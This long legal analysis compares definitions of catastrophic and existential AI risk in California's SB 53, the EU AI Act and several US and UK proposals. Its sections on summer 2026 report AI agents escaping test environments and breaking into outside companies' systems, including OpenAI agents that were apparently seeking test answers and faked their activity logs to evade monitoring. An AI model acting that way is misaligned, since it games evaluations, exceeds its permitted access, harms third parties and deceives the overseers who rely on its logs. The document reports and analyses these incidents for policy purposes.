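The expert group that Newsom commissioned published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, led the group. The September committee analysis relies on the report's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add beyond that of older tools such as search engines. According to the analysis, each kind of conduct in the definition used to require an expert. A search engine can point someone to papers about dangerous pathogens, but a model can combine the information and guide the person through it.

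This explains the list of conduct and the exclusion for public information, but the analysis gives no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion, or for halving the earlier figure of 100 people.

Legislators knew about the warnings of extinction. The June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees that lists human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. The September 2025 analysis quotes the statement by AI experts and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", but it also notes that experts disagree considerably about rogue AI and that the body of evidence is small but growing.

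That disagreement probably best explains the drafters' choice. With an extinction test, a company would have to take a position on the most disputed question in the field before it knew whether the law applied. With a test of 50 casualties, it can ask a narrower question that researchers can investigate in a laboratory, such as whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The casualty test also allows people who think extinction is a fantasy to support the same bill as people who think it likely.

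Existing industry practice made the choice easier. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that the bill would formalize practices the company and several competitors already followed. It argued that without a legal duty, developers under competitive pressure might cut back their safety programs.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary, too low or too speculative?

The line between 50 and 51 casualties is arbitrary, as any numerical limit would be, but SB 1047's term "mass casualties" would have left each company to pick its own number. The exact figure also matters less for a risk assessment than for a damages claim, because a developer can hardly be confident that a weapon its model could help someone build would kill 50 people but not 51.

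The law's other thresholds are harder to defend. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the $500 million revenue threshold because a small company can build a dangerous model, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The experts' report also cautions against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* generally defends the law but criticizes its fixed computing-power threshold, because equally powerful models will fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

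The legislature responds in the law's findings that it wishes to spare smaller companies, and it accepts that further legislation may be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53's low threshold of 50 casualties is useful because the law mostly requires companies to write things down and tell the state about them. If the duty to report began at ten million deaths, the first incident report would come too late to help much. People concerned with threats to civilization may still find 50 casualties far too low, since a single plane crash can kill more, and so low a threshold would be a serious problem if the law banned models or shut down companies. Officials may also receive many reports about modest dangers.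 The Reason Foundation worries that the quarterly summaries will become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed.

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the risks behind it "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee responded by citing the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review from January 2025. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may make it too late to prevent the harm. SB 53 is a reasonable compromise, since forcing companies to disclose what they know is one way to get more evidence. The objection that the risks are hypothetical has more force against SB 1047's release ban, which could have blocked a useful product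 because of a disputed forecast.

### The July 2026 incident

The first real test of SB 53 came in July 2026, about six months after the law took effect. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left an internal test environment, reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

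The agents' conduct fits the definition well, since it lists both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The harm does not fit, because nobody reported deaths, injuries or anything like $1 billion in damage. But the definition concerns risk, so the incident could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk if the same failure could foreseeably have contributed to more than 50 casualties. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit whose caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that does not mean mass casualties were foreseeable.

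At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow was almost certainly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury. The third, a catastrophic risk that materializes, most naturally means that the 50 casualties or the $1 billion loss has happened.

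Deception is harder to judge. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The agents were taking a test at the time, but the law exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one measured hacking. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents wanted test answers and came nowhere near hurting anyone, while critics could argue that hundreds of agents had just shown that they could act together, hide it and attack an outside company. The state's reading is defensible, but it is not the only possible reading of the text, and a court would settle the matter only if the attorney general sued under SB 53.

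The July 2025 draft would very probably have covered the incident. It required a report whenever loss of control damaged property, and it required a report of deception even if the deception did not increase catastrophic risk. The legislature removed both requirements in the weeks before the final vote. Their removal affected incident reporting more than the choice of a 50-casualty threshold did, because a break-in by software rarely injures anyone.

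Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. The bill's reportable incidents included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user asked, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. But the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. The bill's yearly audits might have made more difference. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent this kind of loss of control.

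Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, called the 2024 veto a mistake, arguing that in national security "you don't wait for an attack". Newsom's office replied that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, did not regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. The incident makes it hard to dismiss autonomous AI attacks as science fiction, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks that kill people.

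A company may be more likely to violate SB 53 by breaking its own promises than by causing a catastrophe. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that anyone was killed or injured.

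### New California measures and federal law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On September 9, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and the other creates a registry of auditors by 2029 (*California enacts new AI auditing laws*, Xinhua, 2026). Nine days later, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules. In *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law*, Kuang (2026) contrasts this order with the veto two years earlier.

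Congress could override these state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's Office of Emergency Services can let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York has a similar provision, but companies that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

In September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law such as SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or with existing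 federal law.

The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension" in US AI governance as Newsom considered that year's bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the auditing laws partly because state rules could fragment the market. OpenAI supported them but urged Congress to adopt mandatory, "capability-based" national requirements. Such requirements could cover a dangerous model regardless of its training cost or its developer's revenue, but Congress would still have to decide which harms make a capability dangerous.

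## The European Union: systemic risk from general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules on AI models to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, that pose a "systemic risk". The Act's definition of this risk doesn't mention extinction, and the rules have no casualty threshold. Companies that supply such models must assess and reduce the risk, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

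### The elements of systemic risk

The Act defines risk in general as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition of systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces from the Act, adds four elements:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
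- This impact comes from the models' reach, or from harm, either actual or "reasonably foreseeable", to society as a whole or to people's health, safety, security or basic rights.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build products on a model and on to their customers.

The capability element is relative to other models, so the best model would have high-impact capabilities even if all the leading models were harmless. An older model could also lose that status when better ones overtook it, without becoming any safer.

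The definition refers to the market because the EU adopted the Act largely under its power to harmonize rules for its internal market. This requirement excludes few disasters, since anything that killed millions of Europeans would also affect the market.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the closest the definition comes to setting a minimum probability. It presumably excludes merely imagined harms, which would be consistent with the EU courts' rule that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

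The value-chain element fits a security flaw in a model that 10,000 companies have built into their products. It is harder to apply to a model that escapes from its developer's computers and does damage directly, because no business has passed that model on to anyone.

Human extinction would qualify as a negative effect on health, safety and society, and so would the permanent dictatorship that the US definition of existential risk leaves out. But the EU category also includes much smaller and more temporary harms. The examples in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include easier development of biological weapons and problems controlling autonomous models, as well as discrimination and disinformation at scale.

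### Computing power as a stand-in for harm

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A company's duties therefore begin without anyone having to show how its model might hurt people. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's.

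Computing power is a useful trigger because companies can count it in advance. According to the Act's recital 112 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page), developers have to allocate it before training. Developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company may therefore have to notify the office before anyone can test the finished model.

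Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company can challenge this presumption by arguing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk despite the amount of computing power (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page, begin with the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. Like the threshold, these mostly measure the model and give little indication of what harm it might do.

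As in California, the proxy will sometimes be wrong. An efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold, while a fairly harmless one could exceed it. The Commission concentrates on the most advanced models because they may bring new risks, which nobody can list beforehand. Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, without new legislation. The figure was still $10^{25}$ in July 2026.

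### The risks named in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its chapter on safety and security. Every company that signs must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
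- loss of control, meaning that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

None of the four descriptions gives a number of deaths or mentions extinction. The description of loss of control lists possible causes, including deception, self-improvement and power-seeking, but no consequences. It could therefore cover both a model that wrecked one data center and a model that killed everyone.

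Companies must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes major accidents, concentration of power and harm to animals. They take into account whether the damage would be hard to reverse or "permanently irreversible", along with other factors such as speed and the potential for chain reactions. Bostrom and Ord consider permanence essential to an existential catastrophe, but in the Code it is only one contributing factor.

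In a joint letter published by the digital-rights organization CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the Code's third draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final Code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, but does not make them a fifth named risk. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission nevertheless mentions them alongside the four named risks and describes the whole category as "risks of large-scale harm".

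### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, a company has to define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. For biological weapons, the bottom tier might be a model that is no more useful than a search engine, the middle a model that helps trained biologists, and the top a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

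It then tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be in words, as in one of the Code's examples, which pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

Finally, the company compares the results with its own criteria and adds a safety margin. For example, it might treat a model that tests just below the top tier as having reached that tier, because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities.

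If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot proceed until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it. It may have to restrict or recall a model already on the market. This is much stricter than SB 53, under which a company can release a model it considers catastrophically risky if its own framework allows that. But the Code does not say how much risk is acceptable. If a company judges that loss of control is unlikely but would have a high impact, it still has to decide whether to go ahead, and "unlikely" could mean one in twenty or one in a million.

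The company must send the AI Office a detailed justification for this decision, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and recommends that companies consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading.

Companies must report some incidents that fall far below California's thresholds. They must report a single death within ten days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt. On its face, the breach rule would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which California officials said did not meet their reporting threshold.

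### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission can now demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes (JURIST, 2026, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*). It can also restrict a model's market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

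The first test of these powers concerns two sets of incidents from that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. It then sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

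On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

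### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The Commission may lack the power to act on these incidents because they happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts testing and development before a model's release. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in does not seem to fit that definition.

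Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was not written with agents escaping from tests in mind. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both statements and adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

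The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Impact on the market is part of the definition of systemic risk, which is a separate question from whether the Act covers the model.

The Commission has a better argument if the company was already using the model in its business. According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, purely internal use is generally exempt unless the model is essential to providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. A model that never leaves the company but writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe might therefore not be exempt. This could matter in OpenAI's case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to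 Be Bound by It*, quotes the company's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in. Whether that model was exempt would depend on what else OpenAI used it for. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives four readings of the Act that would bring internal use within its scope, though the separate exception for scientific research complicates all of these arguments.

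The break-ins could also count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking who spoke to Bloomberg. The Code supports this view because its signatories accept that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. The argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells in the EU, because the Act then clearly applies to it, and weak for a model that stays in the laboratory.

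If the Commission fines either company, the EU courts will probably have to settle the question. The answer matters because a company can lose control of a model before releasing it, when it may still know little about what the model can do.

### The case for and against a definition without numbers

The summer's break-ins show one advantage of the EU's approach. A law based on casualties and dollar losses is hard to apply to them, but an EU regulator can treat them as signs of a failure to manage the risks of loss of control or cyberattacks, provided that the Act applies. The EU's approach also adapts more easily to new technology, because companies that sign the Code must use state-of-the-art methods, so its requirements become stricter as those methods improve.

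The drawback is that companies can't easily tell what the law requires. The AI safety organization Apollo Research points out that both SB 53 and the Code refer to loss of control, although policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of it. For example, if engineers can stop a model only by cutting the power to an entire data center, it is unclear whether they can "reliably" shut it down. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for constant experimentation and learning, which it considers to make the regulatory environment less stable. A company could therefore meet the standard one year and fail to meet it the next without changing its practices.

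A careless company can also benefit from vagueness, because it might set the thresholds for its risk tiers so high that its models never reach the worrying ones. The AI Office can object when it reads the company's justification, but it would need enough expertise to argue with the people who built the model.

These problems are tolerable while the regulator is mainly asking questions and requesting changes. They become more serious when it imposes a fine of several hundred million euros, because a company should be able to know in advance what would make it liable. Adding a number of deaths to the definition would only partly solve this, since California's law includes such a number and companies there still have to decide for themselves which risks are "material".

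## Proposals that would write human extinction or superintelligence into law

Existing laws in the United States and the EU do not penalize endangering humanity's survival as such, but several proposals would come closer to doing so. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has argued for an international crime of endangering humanity. Two bills in the US Congress deal with "artificial superintelligence", roughly AI that outperforms people at most things, and a British bill would make building it punishable by up to life in prison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence.

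Fear of human extinction motivates most of these proposals, but only McKinnon's uses something like extinction as its main test. The others mostly regulate what an AI system can do or how much computing power is used to train it.

| Proposal | What it would regulate | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | Conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity" | International prosecution of individuals | Academic proposal |
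| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | AI trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Compulsory government testing | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | AI that outperforms people in most areas, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Up to 20 years in prison | Not passed |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | AI that could defeat the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Up to life in prison | Not passed, and the government does not support it |
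| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some AI research | International ban with monitoring | No country has adopted it |

### Postericide

*Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) defines postericide as intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about near extinction. Like drunk driving, it would be an offense even if nobody died, because the crime is creating the danger.

McKinnon judges whether humanity is near extinction less by the number of people alive than by whether there is an "extinction mechanism", a process that could quickly deplete the population or kill everyone. By this test, humanity would be near extinction the day before a physics experiment destroyed the Earth, even with eight billion people alive. A tiny population would not be near extinction if it could reliably reproduce. The criminal conduct would be creating an extinction mechanism or making an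 existing one worse.

McKinnon bases her proposed crime on what people would suffer in a state of near extinction, such as hunger, violence and the collapse of the states that protect them. She doubts that international criminal law can accommodate arguments about the loss of humanity's future, the loss that most concerns Bostrom and Ord. Her focus on suffering makes the proposal easier to connect to existing crimes, whose victims are actual people.

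To show where postericide might occur, McKinnon imagines a US president who considers climate change a hoax and leaves the Paris Agreement. China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. The mental element would be hard to prove in this case, and McKinnon does not argue that the president would be guilty. On her account, reckless people know that the danger they create is impermissible and go ahead anyway. A president who sincerely believed climate change was a hoax would not know this, so the prosecution would have to show that the belief was insincere.

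The proposal doesn't require a precise probability, because McKinnon adopts a rule from the philosopher Henry Shue under which the odds of a massive loss need only exceed a minimal level. The rule also requires that the mechanism behind the loss is well understood, that the conditions for it are building up, and that prevention doesn't cost too much. Climate change fits this rule fairly well, but AI fits it badly, because McKinnon puts it among the dangers "for which we have far less empirical evidence". An AI developer could therefore argue in defense that the risk doesn't meet McKinnon's threshold.

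The comparison with drunk driving is also weaker than it looks. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit because they have statistics on deaths caused by drunk drivers, but no such statistics exist for extinction. A prosecutor would have to rely on models and expert opinion, and the defense would presumably call its own experts.

McKinnon acknowledges "many conceptual difficulties" and leaves most of them for later work. By her account, every existing international crime requires intention, and none consists of creating a danger, so postericide would break with current law on both points. International courts also try only individuals, but usually only a government or a large company could endanger humanity, so prosecutors would need a principle for deciding which people in the organization are responsible. A rival proposal, for a crime of "omnicide", would cover only the intentional destruction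 of humanity. It would depart less from existing law, but would not cover nearly all of those who risk humanity's survival for profit or military advantage.

No international court has jurisdiction over postericide. The International Criminal Court would be the most obvious court to try it, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much more modest measure on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of AI systems above the $10^{26}$ threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.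 California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

The bill uses the phrases "existential threats to humanity" and "existential risks to humanity" once each. It doesn't define either phrase or refer to the definition Congress adopted in 2022. This matters little, because the phrases only describe what the department must evaluate for Congress.

The bill does define artificial superintelligence, as AI with three features:

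- It can work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

This definition has no direct consequences for companies either. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization, and Congress would decide what to do.

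The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is broad enough to include any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator told it to write 100 meets this definition, as does a system that sabotages its own shutdown mechanism. This breadth is tolerable in a program for collecting data, since testers can report the two kinds of case separately.

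The bill bans release only by developers that don't cooperate, so a company could release a system that had done disastrously in the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless objects that the information requirements and fines amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That prediction is fair, because the bill orders the department to recommend licensing requirements and oversight structures within 360 days, and its stated purpose is to base such rules on testing.

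The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill on September 23, 2026, that would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed humans in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

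The word "destruction" brings this bill closer to an extinction test than any of the other bills. It may have been added late, since *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, mentions only disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Unlike the 2022 definition, the bill also covers an AI takeover that people survive, because it includes disempowerment.

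Under both tests, a prosecutor would have to show only that a system could destroy humanity, not that it was likely or inclined to. Nobody can test this directly, so investigators would have to infer it from narrower abilities, such as hacking, designing pathogens and resisting shutdown. Experts would disagree about whether these abilities together would be enough to defeat everyone on Earth.

Human performance is easier to measure, but a test based on it may cover too much. The September 3 summary refers to systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI models already outperform most people at a broad range of written tasks. The wording Stan reports, "most domains or tasks", is narrower, but it leaves unclear how to count domains and whether a system has to beat an average person or the best expert. These would be serious defects in a criminal law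 with sentences of up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

The bill's temporary pause would be much easier to apply. Stan reports that it would immediately stop work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. A president or Congress could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff.

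In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the bill's sponsors cite recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. They also argue that the bill would hold AI companies to their own promises to stop development if it became unsafe. Some employees of those companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who considers "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of current AI development.

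A central argument against such restrictions is that China would continue while the United States slowed down. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, and the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements. But the ban would take effect even without one, so the objection still has some merit. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

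Sanders had already backed a different kind of pause in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March. It would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from existential risks, among other things. The phrase "existential risks" would have legal effect here, but officials applying it would judge another country's laws instead of estimating the chance of extinction.

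### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, wrote the bill, but its draft does not mention extinction. The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

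ControlAI may have chosen this wording because British ministers and courts already deal with national security but have no practice in judging threats to the human species. The definition loses little by omitting extinction, since an AI system that could kill everyone could presumably also defeat the British army. It may even be too broad. A hacking system that the police could not stop might "circumvent" them and seriously damage national security without being close to superintelligent.

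Since nobody has a superintelligent system to examine, much of the draft deals with the steps that might lead to one. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.

These skills also matter for the main offense, which covers both intentional and reckless development. If a company's work made a model materially better at hacking, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. The presumption is more workable than asking a jury to estimate the probability of an AI takeover, but it assumes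 that better hacking brings superintelligence closer.

The strictest provision would make it a crime to intentionally pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building other AI systems, however weak those systems were. The maximum sentence would again be life imprisonment. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US executive director, says many AI companies have made such automation an explicit goal. He fears that each generation of AI could then quickly build a better one, and wants governments to treat creating superintelligence like building a nuclear bomb. The provision would criminalize research that companies now openly pursue, even when the researchers only want to speed up routine experiments.

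The draft also contains mistakes that are unacceptable in a criminal law. For example, the penalty for failing to take the required precautions refers to section 13(7), but the offense is in section 13(9).

Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The firm notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this bill, though it is considering narrower national security measures. Sobel argues that the bill will at least force the government to confront the threat, and cites a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules.

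Sobel has also proposed a smaller change, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A definition this loose is less troubling in an emergency power than in a criminal offense, because the minister can reverse a mistaken order.

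### A treaty that limits computing power

The UK bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for such a treaty. It argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and that even if the chance were "only" 10%, governments should postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe.

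The treaty is meant to prevent human extinction. Countries would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, keep track of specialized AI chips, and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would not have to assess the risk of extinction, so governments that disagreed about its probability could still agree on whether a data center had exceeded the limit.

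The treaty's limit is a tenth of the one in Sanders's pause, so it would cover many systems that pose no threat to humanity. More efficient training would let developers build dangerous models below the limit, so the treaty has to restrict research as well. The research restriction is harder to enforce, because a large data center needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while a better training method can be written down in a few pages.

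MIRI's researchers accept that governments will not adopt the agreement soon. But it would answer the objection about China better than a ban in one country would, if China joined and other countries could verify its compliance.

### "Super Intelligence" as the federal name for AI

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", as Cappelletti reports. An executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to use the new name for all AI, so "Super Intelligence" in federal documents can refer to ordinary software such as a spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of artificial intelligence.

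The order has no direct legal effect on the bills, because a president cannot rewrite a bill by executive order and the Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders–Casar bills both contain their own definitions of "artificial superintelligence". It mostly creates confusion. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill passed, the Department of Energy might have to tell Congress whether any Super Intelligence was approaching artificial superintelligence. A voter who heard that Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence could reasonably think the ban covered ordinary chatbots.

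If a future law used "superintelligence" without defining it, US courts would usually give the word its ordinary meaning at the time of enactment, and lawyers could cite the government's own usage as evidence that it just means AI. Legislators can avoid this problem by describing the systems they have in mind, as Sobel's bill does. A definition based on the ability to defeat an army and a police force applies whatever the government calls the technology.

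## Whether human extinction can serve as a legal test

Of the statutes covered so far, only the 2022 Act defines a risk in terms of human extinction. The table compares its definitions with those in the other laws and proposals, and with Ord's.

| Definition | Harm | Scale | Probability | Cause | Period | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (2022 Act) | Extinction | Everyone | "Potential", no minimum | Any | 30 years, for the report | Report to Congress |
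| Global catastrophic risk (2022 Act) | Harm or setback to civilization | Global | "Risk", no minimum | "Events or incidents" | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Death, serious injury, property damage | Over 50 people or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | A frontier model doing one of three listed things in a single incident | None | Duties to disclose and report, with fines |
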